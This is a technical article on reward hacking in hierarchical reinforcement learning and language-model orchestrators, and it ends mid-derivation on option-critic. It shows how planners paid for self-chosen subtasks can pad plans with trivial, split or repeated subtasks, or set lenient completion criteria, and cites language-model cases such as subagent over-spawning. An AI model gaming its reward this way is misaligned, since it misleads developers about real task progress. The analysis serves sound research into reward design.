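# Reward exploitation when planners are scored on subtasks they choose themselves

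## How a planner comes to be paid for subtasks it chose

In some machine-learning systems, a planner divides a large task into subtasks and a worker carries them out. Training normally rewards the system when the whole task succeeds. Because that may happen too rarely for the system to learn much, designers often add a smaller reward for each subtask the worker finishes. If the planner receives some of this smaller reward, it can raise its score by choosing subtasks that are easy, very numerous, or irrelevant to the task. The problem can arise in simulated robots that steer by intermediate goals and in language models that assign work to other language models.

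### Reinforcement learning on two levels

These systems learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gains reward for actions that bring the mug nearer the sink and loses reward if the mug breaks.

The standard vocabulary is small, and Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, set it out in a few lines. At every time step the agent is in a *state* (where the robot stands, where the mug is) and picks an *action*. The environment returns a single number, the *reward*, and a new state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions: for each state, a probability for each action. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later ones counting for less:

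return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and below 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The designer's goals affect training only through the rewards. In another example from Dharna and colleagues, a robot rewarded for minimizing visible clutter might learn to hide things in the wrong cabinets.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the policy into two levels, sometimes more. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) describes a version in which the planner, called the manager, issues a *subgoal* after every fixed number of time steps. The subgoal is a state that the worker should reach. The worker acts for that many steps and receives more reward the closer it lands to the subgoal. Klissarov and colleagues point out that this may reduce hundreds of elementary steps to a handful of planner decisions, which are much easier to learn.

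*Task reward* comes from the environment and is based on the outcome of the whole task. *Subtask reward* is for finishing, or making progress on, one subtask. Some of the literature calls it a pseudo-reward because it is generated inside the agent.

### Who chooses, who executes, who judges, who collects

Any system with subtasks has four roles: choosing the subtask, executing it, judging whether it is complete, and receiving the reward for completing it. One component can fill several roles, and whether training favours bad subtasks depends largely on how the roles are divided among components.

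In most hierarchical systems, the planner chooses a subtask, the worker carries it out, and a distance formula determines the worker's reward. The planner receives only task reward, which Srivastava and Jerath describe as the typical practice. *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, in The Gradient, explains that feudal learning, an early scheme in which managers reward workers for reaching goals the managers set, follows the same pattern. A planner rewarded this way gains nothing by choosing a trivial subtask, because the worker earns its subtask reward but the task makes no progress and the planner earns zero. The planner may still choose poor subtasks for other reasons.

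The trouble starts when the planner both chooses and collects. *S3* is a mild case, because Srivastava and Jerath add to the manager's task reward a second reward for subgoals that the worker, at its current level of skill, reaches predictably. Their illustration is a robot that could head for a narrow doorway or for a nearby hallway junction. Both are reachable, but the worker gets to the junction more reliably, so the manager comes to prefer the junction. If the route to the goal can run that way, this is good planning. If the only way on is through the doorway, the same preference could keep the robot in the hallway. (They give their extra reward a special form, potential-based shaping, which is meant to leave the best policy unchanged.)

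The problem is clearer in several newer systems that train only the planner. *E³-Orch* (2026) updates only its orchestrator, a planner that delegates to other agents and tools, and keeps those executors frozen. If such a planner were rewarded for finished subtasks, and the share of finished subtasks rose during training, the planner must have changed what it asked for or how it asked, because the executors did not improve. It may have learned to divide the work into pieces the executors can handle, as intended, or it may have learned to ask for less. The subtask reward rises in either case. *E³-Orch* itself instead rewards task performance, low cost, and plans that are well formed and executable. That last term has the same weakness in principle, since a plan can be well formed and still not help complete the task.

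The choice of judge matters too. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checks a subtask by comparing the state of the environment with a saved reference state. This leaves little room for dispute about whether the worker reached it, although the planner decides which states to save. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) gives the model more latitude by having it write a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer), then the answer, and rewarding it in part for meeting its own criteria. The developers warn that the model could write a minimal set of trivial criteria and satisfy all of them. They also reward the model for meeting a reference rubric that it did not write.

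### The reward formula and four ways to inflate it

Written out, the planner's reward is

planner's reward = task reward + w × f(finished subtasks)

where w is a weight that the designer sets and f turns the record of finished subtasks into a number. The function f can be a count: *Explorer-Zero* adds a fixed amount to the planner's reward for every subtask it declares. It can also be a rate, subtasks finished divided by subtasks assigned, which is one term of the reward in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a language model that directs subagents. Some designs reward the act of delegating instead. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) includes a term that compares the number of calls the planner makes in one round with a threshold.

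A planner can raise f without helping the task in four ways. It can choose trivial subtasks that the worker is nearly certain to finish but that contribute nothing, such as driving to where the robot already is. It can split useful work into more subtasks than necessary, such as wiping each half of a table separately. It can repeat a completed subtask to get credit for it again. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite a well-known similar case, in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Finally, if the planner has a say in the judging, it can set completion criteria that are too lenient, so that a half-cleaned room counts as clean.

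### A worked example

Suppose a household robot has to clean three rooms, and the task succeeds only if all three are clean. The honest plan has one subtask per room. The worker finishes each with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and attempts all three even if it fails at one. The task therefore succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Task reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and w is 0.2. The numbers are invented, but they show how three similar-looking rules for rewarding the planner differ. The table gives the planner's expected reward.

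| Plan | 0.2 per finished subtask | 0.2 × finish rate | 0.2 × finish rate, only if the task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plan, three subtasks | 0.992 | 0.672 | 0.614 |
| Honest plan plus seven trivial subtasks | 2.392 | 0.700 | 0.614 |
| Honest plan, each room split in two | 1.585 | 0.691 | 0.614 |
| Honest plan, every subtask judged complete | 1.112 | 0.712 | 0.614 |
| Ten trivial subtasks, no cleaning | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0 |

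First, the planner can raise its reward through the number of subtasks it sets. The honest plan finishes 2.4 subtasks on average, which adds 0.48 to the 0.512, for a total of 0.992. Ten trivial subtasks, or one repeated ten times, earn 2.0 with the task abandoned, about twice as much. The planner would earn still more, 2.392, by attaching seven trivial subtasks to the honest plan, but real work takes time. The three rooms together are worth slightly less than five trivial subtasks, so if the worker could finish five trivial subtasks in the time it takes to clean the rooms, the planner earns more by leaving them dirty. Lowering the weight raises the number of trivial subtasks needed but doesn't remove the problem. At a weight of 0.02, the honest plan earns 0.56, which 29 trivial subtasks beat, and a language model can write that many in a few seconds.

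A finish rate cannot exceed 1, so under the second rule the bonus never exceeds 0.2. Abandoning the task earns 0.2, compared with 0.672 for the honest plan. Padding the plan with trivial subtasks still raises the total reward slightly. Adding seven raises the expected finish rate from 0.8 to 0.94 and the total from 0.672 to 0.700. However many the planner adds, it gains less than 0.04. Splitting each room into two subtasks also raises the total, assuming the worker finishes each half-room with probability of about 0.894, which leaves the chance of a clean room at 0.8.

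The ranking under the second rule depends on a competent worker, though. If the worker finishes each room with probability 0.3, the honest plan succeeds 2.7% of the time and earns 0.087, while abandoning the task still earns 0.2. The two plans earn the same when the worker's probability of finishing each room is about 0.47. That probability can easily be lower on a hard task, or at the start of training when the worker is weak.

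Under the third rule, the planner gets the finish-rate bonus only when the whole task succeeds. Success requires three clean rooms, so the rate is already 1 whenever the bonus is paid, and trivial subtasks cannot raise it. The honest plan earns 0.512 × 1.2 = 0.614 with or without padding. This works only if the gated bonus depends on the finish rate. If it depended on the *count* of finished subtasks, the honest plan would earn 0.819 and the padded one 1.536. The rule also needs an independent judge for the whole task, because the gate gives no protection if the planner can influence the judgement.

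### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve the intended task. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues trace it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Write J₁ for the expected return of a policy under one reward function and J₂ for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

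J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement by one measure but makes things worse by the other. For example, replacing the honest plan with the ten trivial subtasks raises the count-based reward from 0.992 to 2.0 but lowers task success from 0.512 to 0.

Their main theorem shows that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. The gated finish rate is therefore hackable too. A cautious plan with several backup subtasks might succeed 55% of the time but finish only half of its assigned subtasks when it does. It would earn 0.55 × 1.1 = 0.605, less than the honest plan's 0.614, although it cleans the house more often. So a reward rule that removes the motive for padding can introduce a mild bias against backups. The theorem doesn't establish whether a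 particular training run will find the bad policy, which has to be tested by experiment.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the substitute reward gets lower true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. By either formal standard, the honest plan with seven trivial subtasks attached is not reward hacking, because it cleans the house as often as it would without them. The looser wording does cover it, and seems more useful here because real padding takes time and computation that the example left out.

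### Why designers add subtask rewards anyway

If the planner received only task reward, none of the four manoeuvres would increase its reward. Designers add other rewards because task reward is often too rare to learn from. Many language models are now trained on groups of attempts at the same task. The algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average and makes the better ones more likely, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward. Liu and colleagues calculate how often this happens when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a group of eight attempts that each succeed with probability p, the probability is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 92% at p = 0.01. Larger groups help, but to keep this probability below a fixed level, the group must grow roughly in proportion to 1/p, which requires many attempts on the tasks where learning matters most.

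Rewarding partial completion breaks the ties between failed attempts that finished different numbers of subtasks. In Liu and colleagues' training runs on AppWorld, a simulated collection of applications, about 22% of the worker's attempts received zero reward at the end of training when subtasks counted, and about 39% when they did not.

The other difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which earlier decision deserves credit or blame for an outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt and received one verdict at the end. When an attempt fails, the simplest training methods give a wrong tool call at turn 3 the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Planners are also at a disadvantage because they decide only occasionally. Srivastava and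 Jerath note that the manager in a two-level system therefore receives about a tenth as many observations as the worker.

The gated rule, which came out best in the worked example, has a serious drawback: it gives no reward when the task fails, and failed attempts are where designers most want an extra signal. With the weaker worker from above, whose success rate is 0.3 per room, the honest plan scores higher than abandonment under the gated rule, but 97 attempts in 100 receive no reward. Under the ungated rate, the same plan receives some reward on about two attempts in three, but abandonment scores higher. Most of the reward designs that researchers have tried can be read as attempts to get the frequent signal without the wrong ranking, and each can be exploited in its own way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that every component added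 to the reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

### Where the evidence lies

Seven kinds of system are relevant to the problem, some more than others. The goal-setting managers of classical hierarchical reinforcement learning mostly received task reward alone. They provide a useful contrast because they also chose poor subgoals, but seldom because they were rewarded for easy ones. Option-critic, a method that learns sub-policies together with the rules for when they hand back control, also uses no separate subtask reward, according to The Gradient. Its sub-policies can still shrink to a single step or grow until one of them does everything, so a decomposition can degenerate even without a bonus for completing subtasks.

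With milestone rewards, the designer fixes the subtasks in advance and the agent controls only how often it reaches them. The boat that spun in circles to collect the same rewards is an example. It is direct evidence that an agent will repeat rewarded subtasks, though it doesn't show what a planner does when it chooses its own subtasks. When training scores each step of a reasoning model's solution, the model is rewarded for subtasks it chose, because it writes the steps.

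*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest measured collapse, in a system that writes small programs. Its planner earned reward according to how well a frozen worker handled the planner's subgoals. Without the part of training that imitated reference subgoals, the planner's agreement with those references fell to between 2% and 9%. The worker's accuracy on training tasks still kept rising, but in a single run the finished system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks.

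For orchestrators that create their own subagents, the main evidence of reward hacking is a developer's account. *Kimi K2.5* describes a form in which the planner launches many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that the full algorithmic details are not public. *Explorer-Zero* provides contrary evidence. Its planner receives a fixed reward for each subtask it declares, which could encourage it to declare unnecessary ones. Liu and colleagues raised this concern, checked for it, and found that a larger share of the planner's steps contributed to the final task than in a version without subtasks.

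## Goal-setting managers: feudal learning, MAXQ, HIRO and HAC

Most classical designs use one of several methods to keep subtask reward from the manager. Training can still go wrong because the manager has to learn the value of its subgoals while the worker that carries them out is still learning.

### Reward hiding

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton built a hierarchy of managers. Each manager sets tasks for a sub-manager, rewards or punishes it, and answers to a super-manager. Only the lowest level moves the agent.

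One principle of feudal learning is called *reward hiding*. A sub-manager earns reward for reaching the subgoal its manager sets, even if the manager was wrong to set it. It earns nothing if it misses the subgoal, even if it happens to achieve what the manager wanted. The lower levels can therefore become competent before the system has ever reached the final goal.

No level of the hierarchy is rewarded for completing a subtask it chose. Middle managers are rewarded only for completing the tasks set by the level above them, so they also gain nothing by setting trivial subtasks.

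Dayan and Hinton tried this in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. One manager covers the whole maze, the managers below it cover a quarter each, and so on down to the finest squares. A manager can order a move to the neighbouring area in any of four directions, or a search within the current area. Compared with standard Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, the feudal system was slower at first but then found much shorter routes to the goal. The same thing happened after they moved the goal. They did little to tune the learning settings, so the size of the advantage doesn't mean much.

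Even this small system had a credit-assignment problem. Suppose a manager orders a move south, but the agent moves east by mistake and finds the goal there. Updating on this episode would teach the manager that ordering "south" works. Dayan and Hinton therefore let a manager update its estimates only when every rank below it had done as ordered. This wastes data, because the lower ranks mostly disobey at first. The higher ranks learn nothing from those moves, so the system learns from the bottom up. Reward hiding is also inefficient, since a sub-manager has to learn to carry out every order it might receive, including the pointless ones.

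Later feudal systems keep this division. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies* (2019) applies the idea to groups of separate agents, where only the top manager receives the task reward. The manager faces a version of what economists call the principal-agent problem, because it has to get agents with different rewards to act on its behalf.

### Separate accounts in MAXQ

A designer can also keep subtask reward out of the manager's reward by recording the two separately. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), Dietterich has a programmer define the subtasks and their ending conditions in advance. A parent subtask acts as the manager and chooses which of its child subtasks to run, and when. It can't invent a trivial subtask, but it could overuse one that the programmer defined.

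The running example for MAXQ is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid that must pick up a passenger at one of four marked squares and drop them off at a marked square. Every action gives a reward of -1, and a successful delivery gives 20. The task splits into *get* and *put*, which both call a shared subtask, *navigate*, to drive to a marked square. Each subtask can have a pseudo-reward based on the state in which it ends, typically 0 for the subgoal and negative for any other end state.

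To choose among its children, a parent *i* in state *s* needs to know what each child *a* is worth:

value of running child a = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the expected reward while the child runs. C, the completion function, is the expected reward from when the child finishes until the parent does. Including pseudo-rewards in either would, in Dietterich's word, "contaminate" the values throughout the hierarchy.

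Suppose, for example, that a designer gives a pseudo-reward of 10 for each completed *navigate* and lets the parent choose any marked square. The true reward for a drive of four squares is −4, but the parent would estimate it as +6. Driving from one marked square to the next forever would then score higher than delivering the passenger. Negative pseudo-rewards would instead make the parent undervalue any subtask that might fail, and avoid it even when it was worth attempting.

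Dietterich's algorithm therefore keeps two versions of C for each subtask. The inside version includes the pseudo-reward, and the subtask uses it to choose actions. The parent uses only the outside version, which counts only real reward. Both versions describe the same behaviour, because the algorithm updates the outside version using whichever action ranks highest under the inside version. The parent thus gets an accurate value for what the child will actually do, and a needless drive again counts as a loss of 4.

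He proved that this procedure converges to a *recursively optimal* policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best possible given the policies of the subtasks below it. The result can be worse than the best overall policy. If a badly chosen pseudo-reward leads a child subtask to learn a poor policy, the parent's estimate includes the true reward lost, so the parent can call that child less often but cannot correct it.

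### FeUdal Networks and the meaning of a goal

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, designed a neural network to find its own subgoals. Its manager computes an internal description of the current state and outputs a direction in which that description should change over the next ten steps. The worker earns reward for changing the description in that direction, in addition to the environment's reward.

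A neural network would allow something simpler. The worker's actions depend on the manager's output, so one could train the whole system on the task reward at once and pass the learning signal from the worker's actions back into the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues rejected this because the manager's outputs would then lose their meaning as goals and become ordinary internal variables. Their manager learns from the environment's reward by a separate rule:

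change in goal ∝ (return − expected return) × gradient of cos(actual movement, goal)

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree. Training turns the goal towards the direction in which the agent moved if the ten steps went better than expected, and away from it if they went worse. The manager receives no reward for the worker's obedience.

The manager learns the state description in which the system measures movement, so it has some influence over whether the worker's movement is judged to match the goal. As a further precaution, Vezhnevets and colleagues treat that description as fixed when they compute the manager's update, explaining only that this "avoids trivial solutions". They probably meant that training could otherwise improve the match between goal and movement by altering the description until whatever the worker did counted as the right direction.

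On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, the system cleared the first room in under 200 million training steps and eventually scored up to 2,600. A non-hierarchical network of about the same size took more than 300 million steps to clear that room and then made no further progress until about 900 million. Two of the manager's subgoals, at a ladder and a key, matched ones that earlier researchers had picked by hand. These results are from learning curves that average the best five agents from a large search over settings, so they make both systems look better than they typically were. On some games that need less foresight, such as Breakout, the non-hierarchical network did better.

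When Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the manager through the worker and dropped the subgoal reward, performance fell significantly. They also tried strict reward hiding, in which the worker learned only from the subgoal reward. This did better than the other altered versions but worse than the full system. Hiding task reward from the worker therefore lowers performance, though hiding subtask reward from the manager seems to do little harm.

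### A worker that keeps changing: HIRO

A manager learns by setting subgoals and recording the task reward that follows. Early in training, a simulated robot told to walk five metres east may fall on its back. A million steps later, it can follow the same order. The manager's old records are then out of date, even though its reward function has not changed.

The problem is worst for methods that save experience and learn from it repeatedly, which otherwise need far less data. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a repair and called the resulting system HIRO. Its manager sets a new goal *g* every *c* steps, as a desired change in the positions of the robot's body and limbs. The worker's reward at each step, in the formula that Nachum and colleagues use, is minus the remaining distance:

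worker's reward = −‖s + g − s′‖

Here *s* is the state before the action and *s′* is the state after it. The manager's reward is the sum of the environment's rewards over the *c* steps.

Before the manager learns from an old record, HIRO rewrites the goal in it:

1. It takes the stored record, which holds the starting state, the goal, the worker's actions, the total task reward and the final state.
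2. It draws up ten candidate goals: the original goal, the change in state that actually occurred, and eight random goals scattered around that change.
3. For each candidate, it computes what the *present* worker would do if given that goal, and compares this with the stored actions. The score is −½ Σ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖², where aᵢ is a stored action and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action that the present worker would choose.
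4. It replaces the original goal with the candidate that scores highest and leaves the reward alone.

Suppose the manager once set a goal of five metres east and the robot stumbled one metre north. The current worker would move that way if given a goal of roughly one metre north, so HIRO replaces the original goal in the record with that one. The stumble is then no longer attributed to the goal of five metres east. The more standard correction would keep the original goal and weight each record by how likely the current worker is to repeat the recorded actions. Nachum and colleagues tried this too and found the estimates too noisy to be useful.

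HIRO was tested on a simulated four-legged "ant" in four tasks. In Ant Gather, the ant gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and −1 for each bomb it touches. In the other three tasks, it gets a reward at every step for being near a target. Ant Maze has a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, walking straight at the target pushes a block into the ant's path, so it has to go around and push the block aside. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a chasm and cross on top. The ant succeeds in these three tasks if it is within 5 units of the target after 500 steps. The table shows results for the best policy found within 10 million training steps, averaged over ten runs. It gives a score for Ant Gather and a success rate for the other tasks.

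| Method | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| FeUdal Networks (rebuilt) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SNN4HRL | 1.92 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| VIME | 1.42 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

SNN4HRL first trains a set of varied skills, then freezes them and trains a manager to choose among them. VIME has no hierarchy and rewards exploration. The zeros for FeUdal Networks need some caution because the original code was not available. Nachum and colleagues instead modified HIRO to imitate the main design choices, leaving out the manager's special memory network. Measuring goals in a learned description of the state caused most of the drop in performance, and by itself cut the success rate to zero on all three navigation tasks. HIRO measures goals in raw positions, so its worker gets a meaningful reward from the first step.

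The relabelling matters less than it might appear from the table. Without it, the system still did quite well on the easier tasks and fell far behind only on Ant Push and Ant Fall. Nachum and colleagues also tried to eliminate the problem by training the worker for 2 million steps and then freezing it, as many systems with language-model subagents do. This gave the best result of all on Ant Gather but hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, probably because different stages of the route require different ways of moving, which a frozen worker can't learn.

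### Unreachable subgoals: HAC

HIRO's manager can set a target point that the worker has no time to reach, and nothing in the manager's reward prevents this. Often this may not matter, because the worker's reward increases as it gets closer, and a distant target can still move it in the right direction. HIRO also limits each target to about 10 units away along either horizontal axis.

In Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), the worker gets no credit for coming close to a subgoal, and an unreachable subgoal gives it no guidance. Levy, Platt and colleagues (*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, 2017) designed HAC for tasks with rare rewards and for hierarchies of more than two levels. Each level has at most *H* attempts to reach the goal it receives. A manager's reward is −1 for each subgoal it sets, or 0 if the subgoal reaches the manager's own goal.

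HAC handles the changing worker by training the manager as if the worker were already perfect. Say *H* is 5 and the manager asks a robot to reach point A, but after five actions the robot is at point B. HAC stores the episode as if the manager had asked for B, with a reward of −1 because B isn't the final goal. Levy and colleagues call this a *hindsight action*. The record stays valid however the worker changes, because any competent worker told to go to B would arrive there. HAC also copies its records and replaces the original goal with one of the states the robot reached. This *hindsight goal* guarantees that some records contain a success.

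With these two tricks, every subgoal in the records is one the worker reached within *H* actions, so the records contain no data on more distant subgoals. The manager's neural network still assigns values to those subgoals, and the values may be too high. If they are, the manager will keep choosing them.

*Subgoal testing* closes the gap. For 30% of subgoals, HAC makes the levels below follow their current policies exactly, without the random variation that they normally add in order to explore. If they miss, the manager's record shows a reward of −*H* for the subgoal it proposed, and nothing that happens afterwards counts. The effect depends on the subgoal:

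- For a subgoal that no worker could reach in *H* actions, the manager sees only penalties and learns a value of −*H*.
- For one that the present worker can reach, testing changes almost nothing.
- For one that a better worker could reach, the value settles between the two. It lies nearer the optimistic end, because hindsight records outnumber test records.

Levy and colleagues tested HAC on grid worlds and on four simulated robot tasks, which were balancing a pendulum, moving a robot arm, and two tasks with an ant. On every task, three-level agents beat two-level agents, which in turn beat agents without a hierarchy. Two-level HAC also clearly beat HIRO on the pendulum, the arm and one of the ant tasks. They published these success rates only as curves. A companion paper by Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018), *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*, reports that in a corridor of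 nine squares, an agent with two layers of subgoals came close to a 100% success rate after 3 episodes, while an agent without subgoals needed 8.

Other results favour HIRO. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compares relabelling methods alone on a U-shaped ant maze, and HIRO's did better than HAC's. A second result comes from one of the variants that Nachum and colleagues built to imitate FeUdal Networks. It replaced the old goal with roughly the change that had occurred, which is nearly HAC's hindsight action, and it scored 0 on Ant Maze and 0.56 on Ant Push. These results don't contradict those of Levy and colleagues, who compared whole systems on tasks with rare rewards. HAC's advantage there may come from hindsight goals and subgoal testing, neither of which HIRO has.

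### The price of a subgoal and the price of a miss

HAC departs from the classical rule in one respect, because its penalty makes the manager's reward depend on whether the worker succeeds. This encourages the manager to choose easy subgoals. But the manager also loses 1 unit of reward for each subgoal it sets, which discourages small steps because they require more subgoals.

A small calculation shows how the two forces balance. Let *H* be 10 and the goal 20 steps away. The manager can set two subgoals of 10 steps each or four of 5 steps each. It can also set the most trivial subgoal, the robot's current position, ten times. As invented rates, suppose that with random exploration the worker misses 50% of 10-step subgoals and 10% of 5-step subgoals, and that without exploration it misses 5% and 0%. The table gives the manager's expected return if every miss is penalized. It leaves out discounting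 and the hindsight records, which soften the penalty in practice.

| Plan | Penalty despite exploration | Penalty only without exploration | Same, but subgoals are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two subgoals of 10 steps | −8.0 | −1.9 | −1.0 |
| Four subgoals of 5 steps | −5.9 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Ten subgoals at the current position | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Penalizing the manager for misses caused by random exploration makes short subgoals score better than long ones (−5.9 versus −8.0). Long subgoals score better if the manager is penalized only for misses in tests run without exploration, and it then makes full use of the worker. This is a good reason for HAC to switch exploration off during a test.

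Without a penalty for each subgoal, a manager that stayed still would earn 0, the most any plan can earn because every reward in HAC is zero or negative. A route to the goal with no risk of a missed subgoal would also earn 0. If there were even a small risk of a miss, the manager would do best to stay still. Besides encouraging efficiency, the penalty is therefore the only part of HAC's reward that makes reaching the goal better than staying still.

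A designer could get the same protection by discounting a positive reward for success, as in the companion paper, where the manager earns 1 for reaching the goal. Standing still then earns 0, and success earns a positive amount that shrinks slightly with each extra subgoal. Levy and colleagues note in that paper that overly conservative subgoals lower the reward, so effective policies tend not to use them. Discounting discourages extra subgoals less than a flat penalty does. At a discount factor of 0.98, going from two subgoals to ten lowers the value of success only from 0.98 to about 0.83.

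Experiments with three-level HAC agents provide some evidence for both forces. When Levy and colleagues removed subgoal testing, the managers always learned to set subgoals that the level below could not reach in *H* actions, and these subgoals had high estimated values. When they penalised every miss, including those during exploration, performance was again much worse than with the standard method. They think a likely reason is that this rule favours "overly conservative subgoals", because exploration noise makes distant ones harder to reach. This explanation fits the first column of the table, but they inferred it from the incentives and the poor performance, and did not report measurements of subgoal distance.

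### Credit for the wrong subtask

A manager can also learn the wrong lesson when the worker completes a subtask the manager didn't choose. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2024) studied this in a simple office world. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it picks up a coffee and then reaches the office. Its manager receives a list of possible subtasks, such as "coffee" and "office", but no information about which ones matter or in what order. The worker earns 1 for completing the subtask the manager chose, and the manager learns from the task reward.

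If the manager sets "office" as the subgoal and the worker happens to walk over the coffee on its way, the task succeeds and "office" gets all the credit. The manager has never chosen "coffee" as a subgoal, so it can't learn that the coffee was necessary. Next time the agent may start somewhere else, walk straight to the office without the coffee, and receive no reward.

Han and colleagues fix this by rewriting the record, much as HAC does. Whenever the agent completes a subtask, their method records that subtask as the manager's choice for every step since the previous completion. In an example where the agent also has to fetch the mail, it picks up the coffee at step 9, picks up the mail at step 15, and reaches the office at step 27. The record shows "coffee" for steps 0 to 8, "mail" for steps 9 to 14 and "office" from step 15 on, regardless of what the manager actually chose. The manager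 also sees the list of subtasks completed so far.

Across eight tasks in the office world and a simplified version of Minecraft, their method learned faster than every alternative except on the simplest, the coffee task. Without the rewriting, it struggled even there, because the worker often picked up the coffee by accident. In principle, the rewriting has the weakness that it also credits subtasks the agent completed by chance shortly before a success. Discounting works against this because detours delay the reward, but the published curves don't isolate the effect.

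One of the eight tasks shows how partial credit can mislead a system even when the manager has no influence over the reward. On reaching the office, the agent earns 1 for each of four packages it has collected, plus 5 if it has all four, so a full set is worth 9. Han and colleagues added the smaller rewards because the other methods learned nothing without them. With them, those methods learned to collect individual packages but not the full set, while Han and colleagues' method learned to collect all four.

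### Workers rewarded by the manager's advantage

Reward hiding makes the worker's reward independent of the task, which is a problem if the subtask reward is a poor guide to what the task needs. A worker may learn a turn or stride that works well in general but is slightly wrong for the maze it is in, and nothing in its reward will correct it. Giving the worker the task reward directly brings back the credit-assignment problem when that reward arrives only at the end.

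*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces HAAR, a method that calculates the worker's reward from the manager's *advantage*, which measures how much better a choice turned out than the manager expected. Suppose the manager estimates its chances of success at 0.4, picks a skill, and estimates them at 0.6 once the skill has run. The advantage is about 0.2, and the worker gets a positive reward for those steps even though the task is far from finished. If the estimate had dropped to 0.3, the worker's reward would be negative. In the paper's training procedure, this reward replaces the environment's reward in the worker's records. According to a NeurIPS review of the paper, HAAR starts with skills that other methods have trained in advance and adjusts them to the task.

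This reverses Dayan and Hinton's rule, under which a sub-manager earns full reward for faithfully executing a bad order. HAAR's worker loses reward in that case, and training changes the skill until it is worth choosing. Li and colleagues proved that if the training method for each level improves steadily on its own, the combined policy does too. However, the reward is only as accurate as the manager's estimates, so a manager that overestimates the value of some corner of the maze will, for a while, reward its worker for going there.

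HAAR rewards the worker for the manager's success. None of these papers reports the opposite experiment, in which a manager was rewarded for its worker's success and came to choose trivial subgoals. The closest case is a version of HAC that penalized every missed subgoal. Levy and colleagues suspected that this led to conservative subgoals but did not measure them. Zenkner and colleagues did measure a collapse, but in a program-writing system rather than a robot's manager.

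HIRO would be a convenient system for the missing experiment. Its worker's reward is minus the distance to the subgoal, so a worker whose subgoal is its current state can immediately earn the maximum reward of 0. If the manager received a share of this reward, it could maximise that share in every state by choosing the current state as the subgoal. Only the task reward would favour subgoals that require movement. An experimenter could raise the manager's share in steps and record how far away its subgoals are.

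## Option-critic: options that shrink to one step or swallow the task

In HIRO and HAC, the designer limits how long the worker can spend on one subgoal. Option-critic learns the length of each subtask too, and this can go wrong even though the method gives no subtask reward.

### One reward for every part

An *option* is a sub-policy with its own rules for starting and ending. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, let every option start anywhere and trained everything else on the task reward:

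- a policy inside each option, which picks the actions;
- a termination function for each option, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state;
- a policy over options, the planner, which picks the next option whenever one ends.

Another component, the critic, estimates the return that will follow from each choice, and the other parts learn from its estimates. The designer chooses only the number of options. There are no subgoals, so each subtask's termination function determines when it ends.

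Bacon and colleagues tested this in Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. When the agent had four or eight options, they were most likely to end near the doorways, which earlier researchers had picked by hand as subgoals. When the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, the agent recovered faster than two agents without options. In the Atari game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one to go up and the other to go down.

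"The Option-Critic Architecture" reports that training tends to "shrink" options over time. The paper describes this as expected, because single actions are in theory enough to solve any Markov decision process.

### Why options shrink

Suppose option *o* is running when the agent arrives in state *s*. Write Q(s, o) for the expected return if the option continues, V(s) for the expected return if it ends and the planner chooses again, and β for the probability that it ends. The expected return on arrival is

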